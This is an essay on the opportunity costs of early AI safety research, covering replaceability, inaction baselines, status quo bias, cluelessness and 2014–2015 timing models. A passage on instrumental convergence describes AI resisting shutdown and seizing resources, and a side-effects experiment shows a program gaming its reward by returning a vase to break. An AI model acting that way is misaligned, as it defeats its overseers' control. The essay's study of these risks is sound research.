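# The opportunity costs of early technical AI safety research, and whether inaction is itself a choice

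## What early research costs, and what "doing nothing" means

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A few people took it up in the early 2000s, decades before they expected the systems they worried about to exist. They had little money and few colleagues, so a year spent on one approach could not go to the others, and they had no advanced system on which to test their ideas. The opportunity cost of early safety research is what they gave up by choosing the approaches they did. A related question is whether someone who stays out of AI altogether remains neutral or lets existing developments determine the outcome.

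Much of this research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, treats alignment as a matter of how a system tends to use its capabilities, and so separate from how capable it is. A very capable system can be badly misaligned, for instance because its developers trained it towards a score that only roughly matched what they wanted.

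### The work that competes for effort

Theoretical research tackles safety through mathematics and conceptual analysis, without experiments on existing systems. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not smash a vase on the way, even if nobody thought to mention vases. A theorist asks how to define "side effect" so that one rule covers vases and everything else. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) devotes much of its length to such definitions. It then tests them on a simple learning program in small grid puzzles, so the line between theory and experiment is not sharp.

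Technical safety research consists of theoretical and empirical research. Empirical research means experiments on existing AI systems. In red-teaming, for example, researchers search for inputs that make a model behave badly and record what they find.

Institutional work covers laws, standards, treaties, company rules, advocacy and public opinion. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a developer will manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

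Comparing these kinds of work requires four terms from economics and the ethics of careers. The opportunity cost of an activity is the value of the best alternative use of the time, money or talent it takes up. If a researcher who spends a year on proofs could have run experiments or drafted legislation, the opportunity cost of the proofs is the value of whichever alternative would have been worth more, not their sum. Marginal value is what one more unit of work adds, given all the work that people will do anyway. The five-hundredth person to join work on a very important problem can add almost nothing. Displacement occurs when doing one kind of work causes less of another kind to get done. Replaceability is the likelihood that someone else would have done the same work.

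### Displacement depends on what is scarce

Whether an hour spent on theory takes an hour away from lobbying depends on which resource is scarce.

Money can easily go to one cause or another, so a foundation that gives a million dollars to mathematicians has a million less for a public campaign. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) makes this flexibility one of his arguments for donating, because a donor who learns that another cause is better can switch next year's gifts, while someone with a career in one cause finds it hard to move to another.

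Skill is much harder to redirect. Closing a project on the logic of idealised agents would not turn its mathematicians into persuasive lobbyists, so the campaign lost little by their absence. Their best alternative was probably other mathematics, or perhaps machine learning, and that work is the project's opportunity cost.

Mathematics provides good evidence on how displacement works. Borjas and Doran (2014), in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, studied what happened when Soviet mathematicians came to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. The two countries had specialised in different fields; partial and ordinary differential equations, for example, made up almost 20% of Soviet papers but only 5% of American ones. Some American fields therefore received many newcomers and others very few, and the fields that received few show roughly what would have happened without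 the influx. Americans whose topics overlapped with those of the Soviets subsequently wrote fewer papers and received fewer citations. Many moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing early. The total output of American mathematics did not rise, because the newcomers' papers only replaced those the Americans no longer wrote.

University posts and journal pages were scarce there, so extra talent mostly pushed out existing talent. By the same reasoning, a safety field with a fixed number of paid positions gains little from one more theorist, who takes a position from somebody else. If the field has spare money and unfilled positions, it gains nearly all of that theorist's work.

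A follow-up by the same two economists traced where the Americans went. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, start from a simple condition. Let S be what a mathematician produces in her own field, A what she would produce in another, g the change in her output that the newcomers cause, and C the cost of switching. She moves if

S + g < A − C.

She had chosen her field because S was larger than A, so the condition can hold only if g is below −C, meaning that the newcomers hurt her more than moving would. Many Americans left the crowded fields, which suggests that the harm was large. Those who changed field took longer to produce their next paper than those who stayed. Experienced and highly able mathematicians switched less often than younger or less productive ones, and new entrants avoided Soviet-style topics for about two decades.

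All of these moves took place within one discipline. Moving from mathematics to legislation is presumably much harder, though neither study measures it. The pattern by age matters most for the choice between kinds of safety work. A theoretical programme that recruits a student of twenty-two may draw her away from the other two kinds of work, because she could still go into machine learning or law, whereas an established logician has far fewer alternatives.

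Redirecting research is harder than reallocating a budget. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, to estimate how scientists respond to grants for particular topics. It took substantial funding to get a scientist to shift direction even slightly, although the grants also drew more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. A funder can quickly decide to favour experiments over theory, but it takes much longer, and more money, before there are people able to do the experiments.

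### Replaceability, with numbers

MacAskill illustrates replaceability with a graduate named Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire the next candidate, who might save nine. In that case, Sophie would save only one additional life a week by taking the job.

The same reasoning can overturn a comparison between theory and experiment. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a researcher must choose between two projects, each worth the same if it turns out to matter. A theory project has a 10% chance of mattering and a 5% chance that others would do it anyway. An experiment has a 50% chance of mattering and an 80% chance that others would do it. Looked at alone, the experiment is five times as good. But the researcher makes a difference only where the project matters and nobody else would have done it:

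- theory project: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095
- experiment: 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10

Choosing the experiment now yields 0.10 and has an opportunity cost of 0.095. The net gain of 0.005 is much smaller than the error in any of the guesses used to calculate it.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument in its early days and later apologised for presenting it too simply. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives several reasons for caution about such calculations. An employer that loses its first choice may find nobody suitable at the same salary, or the runner-up may do the job noticeably worse. The simple calculation also leaves out the good that a person who does not get the job is free to do elsewhere.

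Of the two invented projects, these corrections affect the experiment much more than the theory. If the people who would otherwise run the experiment are only 90% as good, like Sophie's replacement, the researcher's contribution rises from 0.10 to 0.50 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.14. If they are half as good, it rises to 0.30. The theory project stays just below 0.10 because hardly anyone else was going to do it. A small error about other people's plans also matters. If the others are equally good but the chance that they run the experiment is 85% rather than 80%, the researcher's contribution to it falls to 0.075, below that of the theory project.

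The case for the popular project therefore depends on a forecast of what other researchers will do and how well they will do it. The case for the neglected one depends almost entirely on the 10% chance that the theory matters at all, and halving that chance halves the project's value. The chance is very hard to estimate for mathematics about machines that nobody has built.

The calculation also omits timing. Others may do the same work ten years later, when it might be too late. Models from 2014 and 2015 account for timing with two concepts. Nearsightedness, Toby Ord's term, is the value lost when people work on a distant problem they can't see clearly. Serial depth is the number of research steps that must be done in sequence, however many people join in.

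### Three meanings of "doing nothing"

An opportunity cost compares a choice with an alternative, and doing nothing is always one alternative. But "doing nothing" is less clear than it looks. In the side-effects problem, for example, a rule against side effects needs a reference point for judging what the robot has changed.

Krakovna and colleagues lower a program's reward more the further the world is from a reference state. The reference can be the starting state, which is the world as it was when the program began, or the inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be now if the program had done nothing. These are the same in a room where nothing moves on its own, so the researchers put a vase on a conveyor belt that carries it towards a fall. The vase is whole in the starting state but soon broken in the inaction baseline.

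Either reference can lead the program to act badly. In a second puzzle, the belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. With the starting state as the reference, the program had an incentive to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, it left the sushi alone. But in the vase puzzle it took the vase off the belt, collected a reward for doing so, and then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the program had done nothing. The researchers fixed this by comparing each step with doing nothing at that step only. Similarly, someone deciding whether to quit safety research after ten years should compare staying with leaving now, not with a life in which those ten years never happened.

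For a human actor, the inaction baseline is what would happen if that actor did nothing while everyone else carried on. That outcome depends heavily on who the actor is.

**One person abstains.** A graduate who might have joined a safety organisation takes another job, and AI developers don't notice. The organisation hires someone else or leaves the post empty. The loss is whatever the graduate would have added, minus anything a replacement adds.

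If the whole safety field did nothing, nobody would work on theory, experiments or rules for the sake of safety, but developers would continue to advance AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, puts annual investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, and that spending would continue without safety researchers. Companies would presumably still fix some faults, because customers dislike unreliable products, so even the work of a whole field is partly replaceable.

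AI's capabilities would stay where they are only if everyone stopped working on it, including the developers. Even then, the effects of its use would continue to unfold. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems.

Stopping everyone from building superintelligence would also take institutional work on a very large scale, which has an opportunity cost of its own. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt, describes how governments would monitor and restrict advanced computer chips, limit the publication of methods that make superintelligence cheaper to build, and steer key researchers towards safer work. An online essay, *What if we just didn't build AGI*, speaks of "actively not building" artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals people at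 nearly all mental work. That phrase describes a halt better than "doing nothing" does.

Arguments about inaction often switch between these meanings. A person who says "I'll stay out of it, and then at least nothing changes because of me" may be right that her absence changes almost nothing. But if she concludes that AI will therefore stay as it is, she is reasoning as if everyone else had stayed out too.

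Aguirre calls the present race humanity's "implicit choice". The description is fair for developers and governments taken together, since together they could stop. It does not follow that an accountant who never thought about AI has chosen the race, because her staying out makes almost no difference to its course. Whether she is still answerable for it is a moral question that people were already arguing over before 2015.

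Governments face a similar confusion. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Waiting is dangerous because developers keep building new systems while officials wait. If developers paused too, researchers could gather the evidence they lack about systems already in use, and the main loss from the delay would be the benefits of systems not yet built.

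## Before 2015: arguments for and against doing nothing

In the early 2010s, mainstream academics did not treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a serious threat, and few people saw any reason to act on it. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey whose first version was released in July 2013, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) collected the arguments for doing nothing and answered them. The survey is hardly neutral, since Sotala worked at MIRI, whose staff already took the danger seriously, but it describes the opposing arguments at some length.

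They found three "do nothing" positions: that AGI is too far off to deserve attention, that it will come but poses little risk, and that it would not matter if machines replaced humanity. In their summary, they added the belief that little useful work is possible yet. They argued that anyone who ignores the risk completely must be confident of at least one of these four claims.

### The case for ignoring AI

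Intel co-founder Gordon Moore and the psychologist Steven Pinker were among those who thought AGI was remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on unlikely futures. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from more immediate threats. This is an opportunity-cost argument against the whole field, and its strength depends on how much attention AGI takes from other problems. A few dozen researchers thinking about AGI would take very little from malaria or nuclear weapons, though a large public campaign might take more.

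Sotala and Yampolskiy replied by comparing AGI to asteroids. Even on the more alarming estimates, an asteroid that threatens civilisation arrives only about once in 100,000 years, a chance of less than 0.1% in the next century. Scientists still think it worth studying how to prevent an impact. AGI seemed considerably more likely to arrive within a hundred years, so it deserved study too. The comparison is a good argument against ignoring AGI entirely, but it doesn't show how much study AGI deserved. Astronomers can find asteroids and calculate their orbits, while researchers in 2013 had no AGI to examine.

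The two authors also argued that nobody could justifiably be confident that AGI was distant, or that it was near. Experts disagreed widely, and they had little chance to improve their forecasts, because someone who predicts a technology decades ahead gets no quick feedback. Some sceptics already held a position close to this. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted the risk but thought more research would be valuable, and the legal scholar Richard Posner wanted to gather information now and leave the main effort until later.

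Some people who expected AGI but not disaster argued that a machine would have no motive to act against people, and that the cleverest individuals have not usually ended up in charge. The physicist David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so a computer could at best speed up the experiments by which people test theories. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered the point about motives by citing work from Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine with no hostility could still seize resources and resist interference, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system that has been switched off cannot reach its goal. The machine would not need to be a superior kind of mind to do this. A program that thinks only as well as a person, but twice as fast, has an advantage in any contest with a time limit, and its owner can copy it.

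A few writers agreed that the danger was real but did not mind it. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, suggested that the survival of one planet's inhabitants is trivial on a cosmic scale and that more intelligent machines would be better successors. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that greater intelligence does not guarantee greater value, since very capable machines might not be conscious, or might have no use for friendship, humour or art. They also thought humanity could change a great deal without anyone now alive having to die.

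The claim that useful work was not yet possible matters most for the choice between kinds of research. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that early theory might show whole classes of AI design to be fundamentally unsafe, and that developers should learn this before investing heavily in them. They also noted that nobody knew which sciences a safe system would require. One approach, in which a machine learns human values, might need economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as AI researchers. If the necessary research will take a long time, it has to start early. This argument supports starting theoretical work in particular, but only if the theory applies to whatever developers eventually build.

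The demand for confidence in at least one of the four claims is reasonable for humanity as a whole. Suppose someone rejects the claim that human extinction would not matter, gives a 60% chance to each of the other three (AGI is remote, it is harmless, nothing useful can be done yet) and treats them as independent. That leaves a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) that AGI is fairly near, dangerous and open to useful work now, which is far more than the chance of an asteroid strike. It would be odd for nobody to look into it. Yet the same person, without being confident of any of the four claims, could sensibly spend her own career on malaria if she could do more good there.

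### Why the present course may not last

Someone who stays out of AI may hope that the world will simply carry on as it is. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argued that in the long run it almost certainly won't. He divided humanity's possible futures into four families:

- Extinction, in which humans die out and nothing meaningful replaces them.
- Recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and recovers again and again.
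- Plateau, in which technology stays near today's level, or rises somewhat and then stops for good.
- Posthumanity, in which technological or economic development changes the human condition radically. This need not involve altering human biology.

Extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened can only rise with time. For civilisations to keep collapsing and recovering, whatever brings them down must be strong enough to do so every time but never strong enough to kill everyone. The cycle will eventually stop if each round has even a small chance of ending in extinction or a posthuman condition, and that chance does not shrink quickly towards zero.

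Bostrom thought it implausible that development would plateau at today's level, because humanity would then have reached its final condition during a period of exceptionally rapid change. A later plateau would need something to stop development. If the only obstacle is a long series of difficult steps, people will get through them given enough time. They could instead decide to stop, but that decision would have to cover every country and every underground group and hold for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it also could not involve anything that would itself transform human life, as worldwide mind control might. Bostrom allowed that a very stable political system with great powers of surveillance might manage it. His later vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason people might want such powers.

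This argument concerns very long periods, so it is compatible with a thirty-year halt to AI or a century in which little happens. It rules out only the assumption that present conditions will last indefinitely if left alone.

A constant yearly risk makes the same point with numbers. If the chance of catastrophe is r each year, the chance of getting through t years is (1 − r)^t. With a risk of 0.2% a year:

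- after 100 years: 0.998^100, or about 82%
- after 1,000 years: 0.998^1,000, or about 13.5%
- after 10,000 years: about two in a billion

A yearly risk that most people would hardly notice thus makes catastrophe very likely within a millennium. The result depends heavily on the rate. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Spread evenly, these estimates imply annual risks of about 0.07% and 0.7%. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then nearly 50% at Leslie's rate and about 0.1% at Rees's. Bostrom warned that such estimates may be too pessimistic, since scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

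The assumption that the risk stays constant is doubtful too. Bostrom gave several reasons why it might fall: people may settle other planets, a superintelligence that turned out well could plan better than humans do, and civilisation may already have survived any technology capable of destroying it. If a yearly risk of 0.2% halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 67%. This is a reason to bring the yearly risk down, but the calculation doesn't show whether faster AI, slower AI or something unrelated would do that.

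Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, later reached a similar conclusion from economic growth. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be roughly 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as the whole world's today. Growth must therefore slow down and stop, speed up until it hits the limits sooner, or end in collapse. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years.

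Some readers objected that creativity might keep raising the quality of life without using more material, and Karnofsky responded to them in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Others asked why anyone should care about a limit thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replied that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, and that to such an observer today's rate of growth has only just begun. That is a fair way to see how unusual the present is, but the objection still has force for someone choosing a career, because a limit 8,200 years away is compatible with several more centuries of ordinary growth. Karnofsky's three outcomes also include a slow, uneventful stagnation, which would give people little reason to work on AI safety.

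### What delay costs

If the future holds great benefits, waiting for them has an opportunity cost. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to put a figure on it. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it contains about 10^13 stars. With very advanced technology, he estimated, the energy of one star could power 10^42 computer operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10^17. If computers could run human minds, the stars could support

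10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

minds at once. Counting a life as a century long, every century's delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10^38 possible lives, which Bostrom gives as roughly 10^29 a second. A more cautious version has no simulated minds, only ten billion biological people around each star. It still gives a loss of more than 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that avoiding catastrophe matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though the figures seem to favour speed. A catastrophe could prevent people from ever settling the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas human decisions might hasten or delay settlement by years or decades. If the usable period is a billion years and each year is worth the same, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total. Cutting the chance of permanent failure by one percentage point gains about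 as much. Bostrom therefore held that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

Bostrom was writing chiefly for utilitarians who want the largest possible total of well-being and count a life that never begins as a loss. His conclusion requires that one person's welfare not count for less because many others are also happy, at least for some large part of what matters. It also requires that future welfare count for nearly as much as present welfare. Bostrom thought the conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but that depends heavily on the rate. At a constant rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay already loses about 1% of the value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of roughly one year instead of ten million.

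The calculation also changes if morality is mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is terrible because it cuts lives short, by an average of about 40 years for the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. That makes it a harm on a similar scale to poverty and disease. Speed also matters if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, because a long delay would mean they die of old age first. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

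*Astronomical Waste* is therefore a poor argument for permanent abstention. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so a permanent halt could itself be an existential disaster. A fifty-year halt that lowered existential risk even slightly would do very little harm by comparison. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later authors tend to use the phrase for the loss if humanity never spreads, whereas Bostrom used it for the loss caused by delay.

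### Checking for a bias towards the status quo

Doing nothing may appeal to people partly because they generally prefer things as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In one study they cite, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the very reliable one. Both groups considered the same options, so the merits of the service do not easily explain the gap, although customers may have moved to areas, or bought equipment, that suited the supply they had.

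Bostrom and Ord were writing about drugs or genetic changes that might make people more intelligent. Many people think the results would be bad overall. In the reversal test, those people consider whether making everyone less intelligent would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe that the present level is about the best available, and they should explain why. Very few of the levels a quantity could have are better than the levels on either side, so it would be surprising if the present one happened to be among them. LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies the same check to lifespan. Someone who opposes longer lives should consider whether shorter ones would be an improvement.

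Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, mentions two ways an opponent of change can pass the test. The change may be risky, or the transition may do more harm than the new state does good. But people estimate risks badly and tend to exaggerate the downsides of change, so Bostrom and Ord devised a second version of the test. In this version, pollution is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a treatment would raise it by the same amount. Most people would want the treatment. If the pollution later cleared and left everyone more intelligent than before, few would want to reverse the treatment. Anyone who agrees with both judgements can't have been objecting to higher intelligence itself.

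The test is useful for AI when applied to the pace of development. Anyone who opposes both slowing down and speeding up needs a reason to think the current pace is about right. Competition and investors' expectations strongly influence that pace, and neither is designed to find the safest speed. They might argue that any attempt to change the pace would backfire, but this claim about transition costs also needs evidence.

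The test fits AI capabilities less well. Doing nothing keeps human intelligence roughly where it is, whereas AI capabilities rise unless developers stop. Someone who wants to keep AI capabilities at their current level would therefore favor a different policy from someone who prefers not to intervene.

### Is inaction a choice?

If present conditions are unstable, abstaining does not preserve them. To conclude that inaction is therefore a choice like any other, and that those who stay out share responsibility for what happens, we must also show that they could have made a difference, that there was a better option they could recognise, and that failing to take it was wrong in the same way as causing the harm. The instability of the world establishes none of these. A passenger on a drifting ship knows that sitting still won't keep it in place, but she may not know how to steer or which way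 to go.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, discusses the worry that nobody can tell which of two actions will turn out better. Suppose you stop to help an old woman across the road. You delay other people by a few seconds, and some of them conceive a different child that day from the one they would otherwise have had. Everything that child does then follows partly from your decision. If each later effect is like a random step forwards or backwards, the good and bad effects tend not to cancel out, because the expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. The unforeseen effects will probably dwarf the help you gave, so the chance that helping turns out better is only about 50%.

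Greaves thinks this problem doesn't affect what you should do. You have no more reason to expect a future tyrant from helping the woman than from ignoring her. If you give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out in the expected value calculation, and you can decide based on the foreseeable benefit. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter on utilitarianism.net, similarly argues that saving a child's life is worth one life in expectation, even if you admit you don't know what will happen in the distant future.

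The philosopher James Lenman rejected this reply because it relies on a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The rule can give contradictory probabilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one twelfth, because red is one of a dozen colours. Greaves answers that some restricted form of the rule must still be right in simple cases like the old woman's. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Burch-Brown (2014) is more hopeful, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the effects of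 a single act.

Greaves does take seriously a complex kind of cluelessness, which arises when someone has definite reasons to expect important effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Early safety research is a plausible example. A 2005 talk on the dangers of AGI might have persuaded a student to work on safety, or it might have convinced her that AGI was possible and worth building. These effects have different causes and likelihoods, so we can't assume by symmetry that they cancel. But the value of not giving the talk depends on the same unknown effects, so it is also uncertain. Cluelessness weakens the claim that abstaining is the safe option about as much as it weakens the claim that abstaining is a mistake, so it is no argument for abstaining.

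Even where one option is clearly better, failing to take it may be less serious than doing harm. Philippa Foot (1984), in *Killing and Letting Die*, imagined rescuers driving to save five people from the tide. She thought they could leave a sixth person to die elsewhere if there was no time to save everyone, but that it would be wrong to drive over someone trapped on the road, although in both cases one person dies and five live. James Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, challenged this distinction by comparing two men who each plan to drown a young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. One carries out the plan. The other comes in, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first.

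Bostrom and Ord mention psychological evidence of an omission bias, in which people prefer a worse outcome that follows from inaction to a less harmful one that follows from action, even where no moral rule against acting seems to apply. This is some reason to distrust a strong feeling that one is innocent because one did nothing. It doesn't refute Foot, because her driver would break a moral rule by running someone over.

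Most people who stay out of AI are very unlike the man in the bathroom. They don't want anyone to come to harm, they couldn't prevent it by reaching out a hand, and they would have to give up a career to take up safety research. If Foot is right, a developer who releases a dangerous system does something worse than a graduate who never joined the field. But some omissions are as bad as acts because of the position a person holds. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer can't excuse himself by saying he didn't push anyone in, and an official whose job is to inspect AI systems has a similar duty.

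Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that people who rely heavily on the difference between doing and allowing should apparently do as little as possible for the rest of their lives. They start from the same distant effects as Greaves. A drive to the shops alters the timing of other people's lives, and in the long run it will help to cause some deaths and prevent others. For an impartial utilitarian, these cancel in expectation. But suppose, only for illustration, that a harm one causes counts for twice as much as a harm one prevents. One death caused and one prevented then come to −2 + 1 = −1, which outweighs the benefit of any errand. Staying at home also changes who lives and dies, but the driver merely allows those deaths, so they weigh less, and she should apparently stay at home.

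Few people will accept this, so defenders of the distinction have to say where the argument goes wrong. They might say that a person does harm in the relevant sense only if the harm doesn't depend on someone else's free choice. Responsibility for a car crash decades later would then fall on the driver, not the shopper. But this also gives AI developers an easy excuse whenever a user misuses their system. A narrower reply is that the rule against harming covers only foreseeable harm. This would still let the shopper go out, but it would not excuse developers who have good evidence of a danger.

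Mogensen and MacAskill favour a more demanding answer. They think people may act despite the distant harms if they accept a strong duty to benefit others and direct their efforts largely to the long-term future, where the good they can do may be large enough to outweigh those harms. Someone who avoids paralysis this way reaches a conclusion close to that of *Astronomical Waste* without starting from utilitarianism. She would need a good reason to ignore a serious risk to the long-term future, though a better opportunity to help elsewhere could be one.

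## 2014–2015: models of when safety work is worth most

In 2014, people who took the danger from AI seriously still had to decide when to work on it. Surveyed experts expected human-level AI to take decades, so proofs and experiments could perhaps be left to later researchers who would understand the problem better. But AI might come sooner than expected, or the necessary research might take a very long time. Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, all of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, each tried to work out which tasks could wait.

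### The value of knowing something sooner

The final chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on priorities, opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was able to do something important and didn't do it. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the passage at length and defends it to his fellow mathematicians. Bostrom accepted that the theorems have some value, but argued that the value of a discovery is that of having the information earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. That may be very little if someone else would soon have found the same result.

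Suppose developers will need a certain proof in 2040. If mathematicians would otherwise find it in 2035, finding it in 2015 does nothing for safety unless other necessary work builds on it. If they would otherwise find it in 2045, finding it at any time before 2040 provides the proof's full value.

Bostrom concluded that many deep questions in philosophy and pure mathematics can wait, because a superintelligence or people with enhanced minds would answer them better than anyone now alive. He argued that today's thinkers should first try to make sure that humanity has such successors. In a footnote, he limited this advice to "some of the best minds" at the margin and said that he didn't want everyone to abandon pure mathematics.

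Haggstrom found an odd consequence of valuing research by how much sooner it produces a result. Two groups announced independent proofs of a result known as Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose the proof would have taken another ten years without both groups. Each paper counts as worthless because the other group had a proof anyway, even though together they gained ten years. Similarly, each safety researcher may be fully replaceable while the field as a whole makes a large difference, so adding up individual marginal contributions does not give the field's value.

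A commenter on the same blog objected that people can rarely tell which results are urgent. For example, Google's search engine relied at first on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was about a century old. Discovering the theorem fifty years later would have done no harm, but a delay of two hundred years would have. Haggstrom replied that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway. Safety research at least has a deadline, the arrival of dangerous AI, though in 2014 nobody could predict that date to within a few decades.

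Bostrom's practical advice put little emphasis on technical work. According to *Superintelligence 29* (2015), Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, he favoured work that would be good in many possible futures and where extra effort would achieve a lot. He thought two activities met these tests: analysing strategy, and building a group of capable supporters and well-informed donors who could respond to whatever people learned later. He listed technical safety research among several other options that might be cost-effective.

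### Ord's five factors

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave similar advice, based on how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He wrote the essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. It describes one factor that favours late work and four that favour early work.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will matter. Ord imagined a woman who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulating AI research mattered more than doing it. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have depended less on luck if she had waited.

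*Superintelligence 29* compares Bostrom's view with a more extreme one from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng likened preventing evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars, a problem so distant that nobody could work on it productively. One participant in the reading group found this partly reasonable for technical work, but objected that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to notice, while the moment when safety research becomes possible might not be obvious and might come too late.

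Course setting is the first factor that favours early work. If a movement is training specialists in the wrong risk, it gains more by finding out in its second year than in its twentieth. Self-improvement covers lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management, political influence, or changes that make an organisation less likely to collapse. A person who makes these gains early has longer to use them.

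Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people may do much better, since some recruits recruit others, and Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred later hours. A movement would have to grow by about 20% a year to do that in 25 years, or by about 14% a year to do it in 35. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart, and that growth levels off once the most easily persuaded people have joined.

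Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in order. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers they have. Ord was least certain about this factor, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. If mathematics is similar, theorists who expected AI in 2040 had little reason to start by 2014. A long theoretical programme like the one MIRI was then pursuing would need much greater serial depth to justify an early start.

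Ord took his AI timeline from a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median was 2050 for respondents who were among the 100 leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI, and he thought there might be more existential risk of all kinds in the twenty-second century than in the twenty-first. He therefore recommended building up people, money and influence for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until later.

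He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much value. He did not calculate either figure, but several discounts multiplied together could produce a tenth. In an invented example, early research has a 70% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of taking a useful approach, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have done it. If researchers without later tools also work half as fast, the research keeps 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.09, of its value. Later researchers can make the same mistakes, however, so the penalty for starting early is smaller than this product implies unless they almost always choose well.

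Ord allowed for some early research on specific risks, which he valued for its effect on later work rather than for the problems it solved directly. It might show whether a risk was credible or which part of it to study, and it might make the subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to join. It might also help the movement raise money and keep its members, which would be hard if the movement stayed abstract for a long time.

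Some of the first readers wanted more direct work than that. One argued in July 2014 that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. The same reader added that concrete projects reveal things that no amount of planning does, and that a movement may break up before it does the work it has postponed. These objections don't refute the five factors, but they make the exceptions much larger. If good recruits come mainly because of good research, research is part of growth, and a movement cannot do the two in sequence.

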